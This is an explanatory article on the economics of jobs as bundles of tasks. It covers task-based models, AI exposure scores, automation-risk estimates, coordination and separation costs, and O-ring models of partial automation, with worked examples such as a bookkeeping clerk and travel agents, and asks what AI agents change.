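# Jobs as bundles of tasks, and what this means for deploying AI agents as workers

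## What jobs, tasks and AI agents are

A job is a set of tasks that an employer assigns to one worker and pays for together. A task is a unit of work with its own output, such as a matched invoice or a finished payroll run. Most jobs combine several tasks, often quite different ones, so economists describe jobs as bundles. Machines seldom take over all of a job's tasks at once, and the worker's pay and prospects depend a good deal on which tasks are left. Economists have studied this for decades, but it has become pressing for office work now that companies deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one.

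O∗NET, the US Department of Labor's online database of occupations, lists 28 tasks for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. Suppose a clerk at a small wholesaler does six of them: coding documents by the firm's own scheme, matching order forms with invoices, reconciling records and reporting discrepancies, receiving and banking cash and cheques, running the payroll, and sending out bills. If the firm buys software that does the coding and matching, this is partial automation, in which machines do some of a job's tasks and a person does the rest. The four tasks the clerk still does are the residual tasks.

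### The task model

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, asked what computers do. Economists had mainly treated technology as something that made a whole class of workers, usually the educated, more productive. The paper starts from the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. A computer also follows stored instructions that fix an action for every contingency, but does so far faster. The paper therefore calls a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Adding up a column of figures is routine, while working out why a supplier's total differs from the firm's own is nonroutine, because nobody can write down all the rules for it.

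Their model puts this into one equation:

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵇ × Nᵇ

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour, and b lies between 0 and 1. R and C are added inside the bracket, so computers can replace routine hours one for one, and the wage for routine work falls with the price of computing. The bracket and N are multiplied, so neither can fully replace the other. As computing gets cheaper, firms buy more C, which makes each hour of nonroutine work more productive. With b at one half and N unchanged, a fourfold rise in routine input (R + C) doubles what an extra hour of nonroutine work adds to output.

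American data from 1960 to 1998 fit the model fairly well. From the 1970s on, workers did less routine work and more analytic and interactive work, especially in the industries that computerised fastest. In the 1960s, this shift was small and statistically insignificant. The task shifts could explain about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of that effect came from changes in the tasks people did within the same occupations.

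The line between routine and nonroutine tasks has since moved. The 2003 paper gave driving through city traffic as one of its examples of a task that programmers could not reduce to rules. Machine learning instead infers patterns from examples, and companies now run driverless lorries commercially on some routes, as the economist Alex Imas notes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* The model still holds if one drops the label "routine" and asks only whether people or machines can do a given task more cheaply.

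Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built their version around that question. In it, each task goes to labour or capital, whichever does it at lower cost. Say the clerk costs the wholesaler $30 an hour and matches 60 invoices an hour, or 50 cents an invoice. If software can match an invoice for 10 cents, including corrections, the task goes to the software. If tracing a discrepancy takes the clerk 20 minutes, at a cost of $10, and the software would need $40 of computing and repair work to do it equally well, the clerk keeps that task.

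Automation in this model displaces labour from the tasks that machines take over, but two forces counteract this. Cheaper production raises output, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do. Firms also create new tasks for people, such as programming the new system or handling the customers it brings in. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls this the reinstatement effect. Displacement and these two forces don't necessarily balance. The paper attributes the slow employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth.

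Automation and new tasks have large effects on workers' wages and hours. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) sorted US workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born abroad, and followed the groups from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wage rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Automation and new tasks together account for 67% to 84% of the changes in wages between groups. Because the study compares groups with each other, these estimates leave out any gain that automation brought to every group, so a 12% relative loss could be a smaller loss in real pay. They also leave out the effects of displaced workers competing for other people's tasks.

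### How researchers compute exposure

Wage data can't yet show the effects of a technology that firms have only begun to adopt. Researchers who want to anticipate those effects judge each task on a list of what people do at work. The list comes from O∗NET's *Task Statements* file, which contains 18,796 tasks, each tied to exactly one occupation. A task is "core" if it reaches 67% on the database's relevance scale and 3.0 on its importance scale. The rest are "supplemental".

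Exposure is a measure of how much of a job's work AI could speed up or do. In the best-known version, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a task counts as exposed if a large language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, at the same quality. Annotators give each task one of three labels:

- E0: the model saves little or no time, or makes the output worse.
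- E1: the model alone, through a chat window, halves the time.
- E2: the model alone does not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

A job's exposure is then a weighted sum over its tasks:

exposure = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here e is a task's score and w is its weight. Core tasks weigh twice as much as supplemental ones, and the weights add up to one. An E1 task always scores 1 and an E0 task always scores 0. An E2 task scores 0 in the measure called α (alpha), one half in β (beta), and 1 in ζ (zeta). The one half reflects the extra investment that the software would take.

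For the clerk, suppose annotators chose the following labels, which are only illustrative.

| Task | Type | Weight | Label | Contribution to β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding documents | Core | 0.2 | E1 | 0.20 |
| Matching orders with invoices | Core | 0.2 | E2 | 0.10 |
| Reconciling records, reporting discrepancies | Core | 0.2 | E0 | 0 |
| Receiving and banking cash and cheques | Core | 0.2 | E0 | 0 |
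| Running the payroll | Supplemental | 0.1 | E2 | 0.05 |
| Sending out bills | Supplemental | 0.1 | E2 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1.0 | | 0.40 |

The clerk's β is 0.40. On α the score is 0.20, since only the coding counts, and on ζ it is 0.60.

A score of 0.40 does not imply that four in ten clerks will lose their jobs, or that a clerk will lose two days of work a week. An exposed task may still take the clerk half as long as it does now, and the software behind an E2 label may not exist yet. The weights also depend on whether a task is core, not on how many hours it takes, so a clerk who spends half the week chasing discrepancies gets the same score as one who spends an hour on them. O∗NET's *Task Ratings* do include how often workers perform each task, but the standard weighting does not use this information.

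Eloundou's team applied the measure to 19,265 tasks in an earlier release of the database. About 15% of the tasks were exposed to a language model alone, and 47% to 56% were exposed once the annotators allowed for software built on top of the model. On β, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Better-paid jobs tended to score higher. The labels were rough. GPT-4 also labelled the tasks, and on β it agreed with the human annotators about two-thirds of the time. The annotators knew language models well but mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to.

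Eloundou and colleagues explicitly defined exposure to cover both AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one, but many readers have missed this. In a recent case Imas describes, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted a ranking of occupations as a weekend project, based on a language model's quick scores of how digital each job was. People shared it on social media as a list of jobs about to vanish.

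The 2023 labels also describe the models of 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. *Extending “GPTs Are GPTs” to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scores to companies. Other researchers have moved from judging capability to recording use, by mapping the requests people send to Claude and ChatGPT onto O∗NET's tasks and activities, as *Extracting O∗NET Features from the NLx Corpus to Build Public Use Aggregate Labor Market Data* (2025) describes. These records show which tasks people bring to an AI system, but do not by themselves show how many of those tasks a firm could take away from the person who sent the request.

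### Why one estimate was 47% and another 9%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years, the most famous figure in this field before language models. They assessed each occupation as a whole. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O∗NET descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each one 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and 0 otherwise. They then used nine O∗NET variables, covering dexterity and perception, creativity, and social intelligence, to extend these judgements to 702 occupations.

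In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) built on the same approach but assessed individual jobs instead of whole occupations. They used a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that asks workers what they do in their jobs. They estimated that 9% of jobs in the United States were automatable. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, with 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria.

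Estimating automation risk by occupation can give a higher figure than estimating it by individual job. Suppose 1,000 people work as accounts clerks and experts judge the occupation automatable. An estimate by occupation counts all 1,000 as at risk. If 700 of them report that they also deal with customers face to face, or do something else that machines find hard, an estimate by individual job may count only the other 300. Arntz and colleagues found that workers commonly did some tasks that were difficult to automate, even in occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high-risk.

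Task-level estimates vary too. The Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018) reports that a later OECD working paper put 14% of jobs in 32 countries at high risk of automation, meaning a chance of at least 70%.

None of these figures is a forecast of unemployment. Arntz and colleagues explain that firms adopt new technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and the technology itself creates demand for labour. The figures also don't show what AI can do in 2026. Frey and Osborne expected creative and social work to resist automation for another decade or two, partly because the chat programs of the time could not pass for human. The comparison is still useful because the two US estimates start from much the same view of technology, and moving from occupations to individual jobs was enough to cut the estimate to a fifth of its size.

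### Two assumptions, and what agents change

Exposure scores assume that tasks are separable, so that automating one leaves the others unchanged and the effects can simply be added up. Imas thinks this is almost certainly wrong for most real jobs. If software codes the wholesaler's invoices badly, the clerk's reconciling takes longer, and the time saved on coding goes into reconciling. In the extreme case, which economists call O-ring production, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole. Eloundou and colleagues noted that some tasks depend on others, and that doing a job well may require skills that no task list mentions. They wrote that if the breakdown into tasks misdescribes how people work, most of their exposure analysis fails. Exposure scores also assume that a firm can hand one task to a machine without disturbing the rest. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why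 Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026), the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs consist of tasks that have to go together.

The other assumption is that job boundaries stay fixed. An exposure score for the clerk assumes the same six tasks before and after the software arrives. But the wholesaler could add credit control to the four remaining tasks, or divide those four among other staff and abolish the post. The history in Autor, Levy and Murnane suggests that the tasks in a job change while its title stays the same, and the database keeps changing too. For release 31.0, O∗NET added or updated task ratings for 205 occupations and emerging tasks for 49. *A Task-Based Theory of Occupations* derives job boundaries from a model in which tasks are spread over a space of cognitive and manual skill. Each type of worker gets a region of that space,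 and the tasks in the region make up an occupation. A machine that takes over part of the space could then change the boundaries of every nearby job. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists as an open question whether economists can keep analysing AI task by task or need a richer notion of jobs.

AI agents challenge both assumptions more than earlier machines did. A payroll program does one fixed task, following steps its programmers set in advance. An AI agent can take a goal, such as closing the month's accounts, and choose its own steps. It might open the ledger, match the invoices, find that an order form is missing, write to the supplier and continue when the supplier replies. It can thus complete a sequence of tasks that one clerk used to do.

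## Why several tasks are kept in one job

A firm that deploys an AI agent can give it one task, several tasks or a whole job. Which works best depends on why one person was doing all the tasks. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* that people produce more when they specialise, because they get better at the task, switch between tasks less often and can use equipment made for the task. By that logic, the wholesaler should hire one person to match invoices, another to bank cheques and a third to run the payroll. A small firm may not have enough payroll work to fill anyone's week, but that doesn't explain why doctors in large hospitals examine patients, diagnose them and prescribe treatment, since there is enough of each task there for people to specialise.

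### The cost of coordinating specialists

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1992 that the cost of coordinating specialists limits how far firms divide up work. People who share a job have to tell each other what they have done and wait for each other, and they may have conflicting incentives. Gong and Png (2023), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, put this into a small model. A worker who does two tasks puts effort e₁ into one and e₂ into the other, at a cost of C(e₁, e₂). If two specialists divide the tasks, the cost is

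C(κe₁, 0) + C(0, κe₂)

Here κ (kappa) is at least 1 and measures how much coordination adds to each person's effort. When one person does both tasks, effort on one can make the other harder, because switching is tiring and both draw on the same attention. The firm should keep the tasks together if this interference is a smaller burden than coordination.

For example, let C = e₁² + e₂² + ½e₁e₂, where the last term is the interference, and let each task need one unit of effort. One person doing both tasks costs 2.5. If κ is 1.2, two specialists cost 2.88, so the firm keeps both tasks in one job. If κ is 1.1, they cost 2.42, so the firm splits the job.

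A machine offers another way to specialise. It takes over one task and the worker concentrates on the other, so there is no second person to coordinate with. In the example, the worker's remaining task costs 1. Even if the machine costs as much to run as a person, also 1, the total is 2 plus the price of the machine. Automation is therefore cheaper as long as that price is below 0.5.

Gong and Png tested this with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan and pack the shopping and then collect payment. Four outlets of a Singapore supermarket group had some ordinary counters and some "scan-only" counters, where the customer paid at a machine. By arrangement with the managers, cashiers rotated between the two, so the researchers could compare each cashier's work at both. Taking no payments would by itself let cashiers serve more customers, so Gong and Png measured scanning speed instead. Cashiers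 scanned more than 10% faster at the scan-only counters, and the gain was larger among slower cashiers. At the ordinary counters, cashiers who scanned 1% faster took about 0.66% longer to collect payment, which suggests that the two tasks competed for effort.

The experiment shows that workers can gain from specialising when a machine takes the other task. It does not show how much coordination cost the machine avoided, because no counter had one person scanning and another collecting payment. Gong and Png also could not fully rule out that customers behaved differently at the two kinds of counter. Payment is unusually easy to separate, since the machine needs only the total. By contrast, a clerk who reconciles the wholesaler's records may need to know why an invoice got a particular code.

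### Adapting tasks to one another

Coordination is easy when everyone knows in advance what the others will do. Tasks on an assembly line depend closely on one another, but each worker can do just one because a script fixes every movement. Dessein and Santos (2006), in *Adaptive Organizations*, studied what happens when workers have to respond to conditions that only they can see. In one of their examples, separate groups at Kodak designed the parts of a camera at the same time, from the same basic design. The groups made changes along the way, often improvements, without telling one another, so the parts usually did not fit together.

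In one model, a worker can stick to the plan or adapt a task to local conditions. Adapting makes that task better, but colleagues whose work has to fit with it may misunderstand the message about the change. If one person does both tasks, no message is needed, though the firm loses some of the benefit of specialisation. Firms therefore choose broader jobs when conditions are less predictable.

The effect of better communication is less obvious. In a simplified version with four tasks, workers either follow the plan exactly or adapt fully. Following the plan costs 6 per task, because the work fits local conditions badly. If workers adapt, they must explain each change to whoever does the other tasks, and each misunderstanding costs 4. Giving each worker two tasks adds 1 per task because workers specialise less. The table shows the expected cost per task.

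| Share of messages understood | Follow the plan, one task each | Adapt, one task each | Adapt, two tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

When communication is poor, the firm does best with narrow jobs and a fixed plan. When half the messages get through, broad and flexible jobs work best, and when most get through, narrow jobs are best again. Dessein and Santos used the shift from narrow to broad jobs to explain why many firms broadened jobs as information technology spread, although economists had expected more specialisation. If AI makes communication easier, jobs could become broader or narrower.

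### Shared context and learning

Someone who takes over half-finished work has to find out what has already been done. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) treats this as the main reason for keeping tasks together. Wages are a reason to separate them. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so a firm that adds simple tasks to an expert's job pays an expert's wage for simple work.

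Say the wholesaler's clerk spends two hours a day tracing discrepancies, which requires someone paid $30 an hour, and six hours matching invoices, which an assistant could do for $20 an hour. One person doing both costs $240 a day. Two people cost $180, plus the time the clerk spends working out what the assistant did with each disputed invoice. If that takes more than two hours a day, keeping both tasks in one job is cheaper. If better notes on the assistant's work cut that time to half an hour, splitting the job costs $195 and is cheaper. AI that only keeps those notes could therefore change how the tasks are divided without automating either one. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between skill and coordination, and makes no general prediction about whether AI will broaden or narrow jobs.

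Doing one task can also make a worker better at another. The economist Philip Trammell argues in *Workflows and Automation* that this may be why employers hire people for jobs instead of paying them by the task. He calls a cluster of tasks strongly linked in this way a workflow, and shows that automating the first few tasks in it may add little or nothing to output. Workers still do some of the tasks a machine could do, because the practice keeps them good at the rest.

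A clerk might spend 10 hours a week coding documents, 10 hours matching invoices and 20 hours tracing discrepancies. Coding teaches the clerk how each supplier's paperwork works, which speeds up the other two tasks. If software takes over only the coding, matching and tracing take 40 hours instead of 30, so the firm gains nothing and may as well leave the coding with the clerk. If software can do the matching too, the clerk only has to trace discrepancies. Even if that takes 30 hours instead of 20 because the clerk has had less practice, the week's work falls from 40 hours to 30, so the firm saves time only when software does both tasks.

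This result is theoretical and holds only where spillovers are large. In those cases, small gains from an early AI tool are a poor predictor of the gains from a more complete one. Imas points out that fitting AI into an existing organisation is expensive, so a firm has more reason to invest if it can automate the whole job and not just one task. Trammell adds that large-scale automation could raise output further if machines also learn by doing and can cover a wider range of tasks than any one person.

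### One person's liability for the whole

When several people contribute to one result, it is hard to tell whose work caused a failure. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made this point about teams, and Garicano applies it to AI in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. If software drafts a company's accounts and they turn out to be wrong, the bank and the regulator want a person to hold responsible. An accountant who signs an audit takes on that legal liability and has to understand the underlying work to sign safely. Liability therefore tends to keep interpretation, checking and approval in the same job.

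Garicano compares accountants with the bookkeeping and accounting clerks of the wholesaler example. Frey and Osborne had estimated a 94% probability that accountants and auditors would be automated. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680, and projects 5% job growth through 2034, compared with a 6% fall for the clerks. Garicano attributes the difference to how easily the tasks can be separated. Recording transactions is easy to separate from the rest of the work, while the accountant's tasks belong together. The figures fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, because they are projections and because the clerks' tasks are also easier to automate.

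Unlike the other forces, liability rests on law and contracts, so a more capable AI system does not remove it. A legislature or an insurer could remove it, for instance by accepting a software company's guarantee in place of a signature.

### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, combine these forces into a single separation cost. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can help with one of them. AI can either assist a worker who keeps both tasks or do that one task by itself while the worker does the other. A bundle is weak if a firm can separate the tasks cheaply, and strong if separating them costs so much that AI only assists.

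A travel agent might charge $100 to arrange a trip, $50 for searching and booking and $50 for advice. If AI halves the time the agent spends searching and booking, at almost no cost, the trip costs $75. If a website does the searching and booking for $5 instead, and the agent sells only the advice, the trip costs $55. But splitting the tasks adds costs, for instance because the agent must find out what the customer has already booked and fix mistakes. The agent keeps both tasks unless these added costs are less than $20.

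How much work the agents have then depends on demand. With a separation cost of $5, a trip costs $60 and needs half as much of an agent's work as before, so the number of trips would have to double to keep the agents' total work the same. If demand is inelastic, customers buy only a little more when prices fall. At an elasticity of 0.5, meaning that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%, trips rise by 29% and the agents' total work falls by 35%. At an elasticity of 2, their total work rises by 39%. Garicano and colleagues therefore predict that AI will replace labour in weak bundles once demand is sufficiently inelastic.

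A strong bundle reduces the loss but may not prevent it. The agents' total work falls by 13% at $75 a trip and an elasticity of 0.5. They also keep nearly all the revenue, whereas they receive $50 of each $60 when the tasks are separated.

Real travel agents went through something like this. According to Silicon Continent, their employment in the United States is more than 60% below its dot-com-era peak, while their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Many of those who stayed moved into luxury travel and charged for planning. Garicano concludes that machines took over the part of the job that was easy to separate, leaving the rest to agents. The average would also have risen if low-paid agents had left, so the earnings figures do not show how much any individual gained.

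Garicano lists three traits that make a bundle stronger. Two are the learning spillovers and the difficulty of assigning blame described above. The third is unpredictable demand, because a firm can't send each task to the right worker if it doesn't know which tasks a customer will need. A call about a small bug may turn into a dispute over the customer's account. Wu studied a customer-service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. The firm still needed people to notice what customers were not saying outright and to prevent exchanges that might end up on social media. A senior manager said that separating this work from routine calls would mean constant switching between AI and people, which would cost too much.

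The same occupation can be a weak bundle in one workplace and a strong one in another. A radiologist's job is hard to split when it includes talking to patients and advising surgeons. But Gong, Li and Liu (2026) report in *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* that radiologists at iKang, a Chinese chain of check-up clinics, mostly read images, and that the company went from 400 radiologists to 160 after it introduced AI and centralised the reading.

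Garicano, Li and Wu develop the argument in a book, *Messy Jobs: The Work That AI Cannot Reach* (HKU Centre for AI, Management and Organization, 2026). In a later talk, Garicano said that only a few per cent of jobs consist of clean tasks whose results are easy to verify (Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026). In his view, most careers combine thinking with social, physical or relational work. These shares are Garicano's judgement, and they matter because the book expects AI to replace people fastest in jobs made up of clean tasks.

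### Recombining the tasks that are left

A firm can keep the old job, take a task out of it, or build new jobs from the tasks that remain. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans) describes a hospital where radiologists classify images and consult with physicians, while quality assurance and oversight of AI models belong to a separate technical role. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could combine consultation and model oversight in one broad clinical job, or give consultation to a senior clinician and oversight to a specialist.

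Forecasts that assume the old job stays the same can therefore be too low or too high. A forecaster who subtracts coding and matching from the clerk's hours and pay will guess too low if the wholesaler adds credit control to the job and pays more for skill at persuading late payers, and too high if it abolishes the post. Studies of past wages have the same problem. Gans showed in the first version of his paper that a statistical estimate based on the old jobs can even have the wrong sign, so that exposure to AI appears to raise wages when it lowers them, or the reverse.

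Whether a job splits or widens depends partly on the machine. In the revised paper, Gans finds that automation splits a job if the machine has standardised interfaces that let anyone pass work to it and take work from it. If operating the machine requires the job holder's own knowledge of the case, the job can widen instead. A strong bundle may also protect one worker at another's expense. An audit partner whose signature the client needs could keep a broad job and use AI for checks that a junior used to do, so the firm would no longer need the junior.

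There is still little direct evidence of recombination. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) examines postings on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Postings that asked for AI skills or tools, or for people to improve AI output, had an average of 3.35 distinct tasks, compared with 3.19 in other postings. The combinations of tasks differed more than the number of tasks. Uncommon pairs, defined as those that had appeared in fewer than 200 postings before the generative-AI era, made up 8.4% of all pairs in the average AI-related posting and 2.4% in the others.

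In 98.6% of the uncommon pairs in AI-related postings, each task had already been common enough on its own, but clients had seldom asked for the two together. The largest group of these pairs combined an AI task with a traditional one, so the data mainly show clients buying AI work along with the work needed to finish the product. Chin and colleagues caution against concluding that AI has broadly caused traditional tasks to recombine with each other. The postings were also for freelance projects, which differ from permanent jobs.

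Another weakness of job advertisements is that their wording can change when the jobs have not. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese advertisements, found that technical work increasingly appeared in the same posting as coordination, documentation and compliance. Jobs may have become broader, or employers may just be pasting more stock phrases into their advertisements, so the study treats the pattern as descriptive.

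### Judging a bundle's strength before splitting it

A firm seldom knows the separation cost until it has tried to split the job. Economists could therefore reason in a circle, calling a bundle strong because the job survived or weak because it shrank, and the theory would fit any outcome. Garicano's three traits help because one can look for them in advance, but they do not give a figure to compare with the price of an AI agent. According to Markus' Academy, Garicano acknowledged in the July talk that there is no good research yet on which bundles will survive.

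*Healthcare AI for Automation or Allocation?* (Ercole, 2026) begins to apply the theory to healthcare at a level of detail that economists have rarely attempted. It takes task descriptions and frequencies from O∗NET and uses a language model to assign each task to one main category of coordination cost. These labels indicate what kind of friction a task involves, but a hospital would also need to know how many hours or errors it would add by moving the task elsewhere.

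AI agents may also lower the separation cost, because an agent can read the same ledger and emails as the clerk, log every step and write a summary for whoever takes over. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models agents as capital that lowers coordination costs inside firms and lets each manager supervise more people. Garicano regards falling coordination costs as the real threat to workers. AI would take over more tasks and leave only stripped-down jobs that many people could do, so pay would fall. The model in Dessein and Santos allows for a better outcome, in which firms use the easier communication to adapt more and therefore want people with broad jobs. There is little evidence for either prediction so far.

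An agent that can do the whole cluster of tasks avoids the separation cost. If it codes the invoices, matches them and traces the discrepancies, it keeps the context and no one has to hand anything over. A high separation cost protects the clerk from losing one of those tasks, but not from losing all of them at once. Liability may still keep a person in the job, though perhaps only to review and sign.

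To show that a bundle is strong, researchers would need cases where a firm could split the job and was worse off when it did. The job's survival is not enough evidence, because firms adopt technology slowly and rising demand can hide a shrinking role. The cashier experiment suggests a better test. An accounts department could rotate its clerks between doing all the work themselves, doing it all with AI assistance, and leaving the matching entirely to an agent. Researchers would then compare the full cost of producing a correct set of accounts, including queries, rework and errors that surface months later. If splitting the job still cost the most once the clerks were used to it and the agent could see all the relevant records, the bundle would be strong for that firm and that agent. Researchers would need to repeat the test when a better agent became available. Customers' choices could also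 provide evidence. If people can buy the automated part cheaply by itself and still pay more to have one person handle everything, separation must have some disadvantage for them.

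## How the residual tasks affect output, pay and headcount

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. He meant this optimistically, since the remaining work could grow to fill the day and each worker would produce far more. Gans points out that lawyers in that position might instead have less work, so that firms need fewer of them. Either could happen to the wholesaler's clerk, who has more time to trace discrepancies once software does the coding and matching. Whether the clerk's job improves or disappears depends on how much the extra care is worth, how many other people could do the residual tasks, and how far demand grows as costs fall.

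### Output when qualities multiply

Michael Kremer introduced the O-ring model of production in 1993 and named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, failure at a single task can ruin the whole product. If a product takes ten tasks and each succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of the products work. If each succeeds 95% of the time, only 60% do, so a drop of four percentage points at every task cuts output by a third. David Autor drew a more hopeful lesson from the same model in 2015, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022). He argued that when machines make part of the work cheaper or more reliable, the part that people do becomes more valuable.

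Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a single job. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. All the tasks are alike, so the worker does best to divide the time equally. Each task then has quality ah/n, and output is the product of all n qualities:

output by hand = (ah / n)ⁿ

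A machine does a task at a fixed quality θ (theta). If machines take over k of the tasks, the worker has the same h hours for the other n − k:

output with k tasks automated = θᵏ × (ah / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Automation therefore changes output in two ways. The machine may do its tasks better or worse than the worker did. The worker also has more time for the residual tasks and does each one better, which is called the focus effect.

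Suppose a job has four tasks and ah is 4, so that when the worker does every task by hand, each has quality 1 and output is 1. Suppose also that the machine is a fifth worse than the worker at every task, so θ is 0.8.

| Tasks automated | Quality of each residual task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 2.05 |
| 4 | none left | 0.41 |

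With two tasks automated, output is more than two and a half times its starting level, even though the machine does both tasks worse than the worker did. Automating a third task lowers output by a fifth. The worker's contribution stays at 4, because one residual task at quality 4 gives the same product as two at quality 2, but the machine's lower quality on the third task reduces the total. Automating the last task removes the worker's contribution, and output falls below its starting level.

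The machine quality, θ, needed to increase output rises with each task automated. In this example, automating the first task increases output if θ is above 0.42, the second if θ is above 0.59, and the third if θ is above 1. Automating the last task increases output only if θ exceeds 4, because the worker by then spends the whole day on that task and does it at quality ah, which is 4. In general, the machine must do the last task n times as well as the worker did when dividing the day among n tasks. These thresholds don't account for wages or the cost of the machine. A firm may accept lower output if automating the last task saves a salary.

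The numbers also depend on strong assumptions, including that quality rises in proportion to the time spent on a task. If quality rises only with the square root of time, output in the example peaks at 1.28 instead of 2.56, and the threshold for the last task falls from 4 to 2. Some tasks have a quality ceiling. Once the payroll is correct, the clerk cannot improve it by spending another hour on it. The focus effect should be largest for open-ended tasks such as tracing discrepancies or negotiating with a supplier.

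The model also treats all tasks as equal and essential, but the accounts are still usable if the clerk sends the bills out a day late. It assumes that the worker spends all the freed time on the residual tasks for the same product. In practice, the clerk may spend some of it checking the machine's work, or the firm may give the clerk a second set of accounts. The Singapore cashiers worked faster when a machine took the payments, but that experiment did not measure quality. Economists have also looked for the focus effect in banks.

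### How pay can rise and then collapse

In the O-ring model, better machines can raise a worker's pay because the quality of the machines' tasks multiplies the value of the worker's tasks. Better machines also make it easier for the firm to do without the worker. The table shows these opposing effects for the same four-task job. It compares what the firm produces when it keeps the worker and automates the number of tasks that maximizes output to what machines would produce alone. If machines cost nothing, the difference is the most the firm would pay to keep the worker.

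| Machine quality (θ) | Best output with the worker | Output of machines alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.56 | 0.41 | 2.15 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 3.5 | 171.5 | 150.1 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

The worker's skill is the same in every row. Up to a machine quality of 3, the worker becomes more valuable to the firm as the machine improves. After that the value falls, and at 4 the firm has no reason to keep the worker. Gans similarly warns that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is hard to predict, because the worker may be contributing more while the firm's alternative to the worker is also improving.

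The last column gives an upper limit on pay. If many people can do the last remaining task, they will compete for the job, and the firm will keep most of the gain. Pay comes closer to the limit if the task requires rare skill or knowledge of that firm. Either way, rising pay in a partly automated job is poor evidence that the job is safe. A new AI model can be much more capable than the one before it, so a job could go from the peak to the bottom of the table without a gradual decline to warn the worker.

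### Why firms automate several tasks at once

Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may automate several tasks at once even when machines improve gradually. The reason is the focus effect, in which freed time is worth more when the worker has fewer tasks left to spend it on. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating another.

Suppose that in the four-task job a machine costs the equivalent of 2 units of output per task, and the firm keeps the worker in any case. At a machine quality of 1.1, automating one task leaves 0.61 units after the machine's cost, and automating two leaves 0.84. The worker produces 1 unit by hand, so the firm automates nothing. At a quality of 1.2, automating one task leaves 0.84, two leaves 1.76 and three leaves 0.91, so the firm goes directly from automating no tasks to automating two. If it ran a trial with only one, it would lose money and might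 conclude that the technology was not ready. Trammell's argument about learning, in which automating part of a workflow may gain nothing, leads to the same practical problem for a different reason.

This job's average exposure score, the share of its tasks that the machine can do, would rise from 25% to 50%, 75% and then 100% as the machine improves, but the firm needs the worker just as much at 75% as at 25%. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. They recommend looking instead for bottlenecks, the residual tasks that limit the quality of the whole.

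A job with few tasks can be at high risk even if its exposure score is low. Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. It is the only task that people still do in the job at the first firm, but one of 20 at the second. Suppose each firm employs 100 people in the job at $60,000 a year. The first firm would save its entire wage bill for the job, $6 million a year, so the investment would pay for itself in 20 months. If the 20 tasks at the second firm take equal time, automating one frees 5% of the workers' time, worth $300,000 a year, and the investment takes 33 years to pay off unless the focus effect adds a lot.

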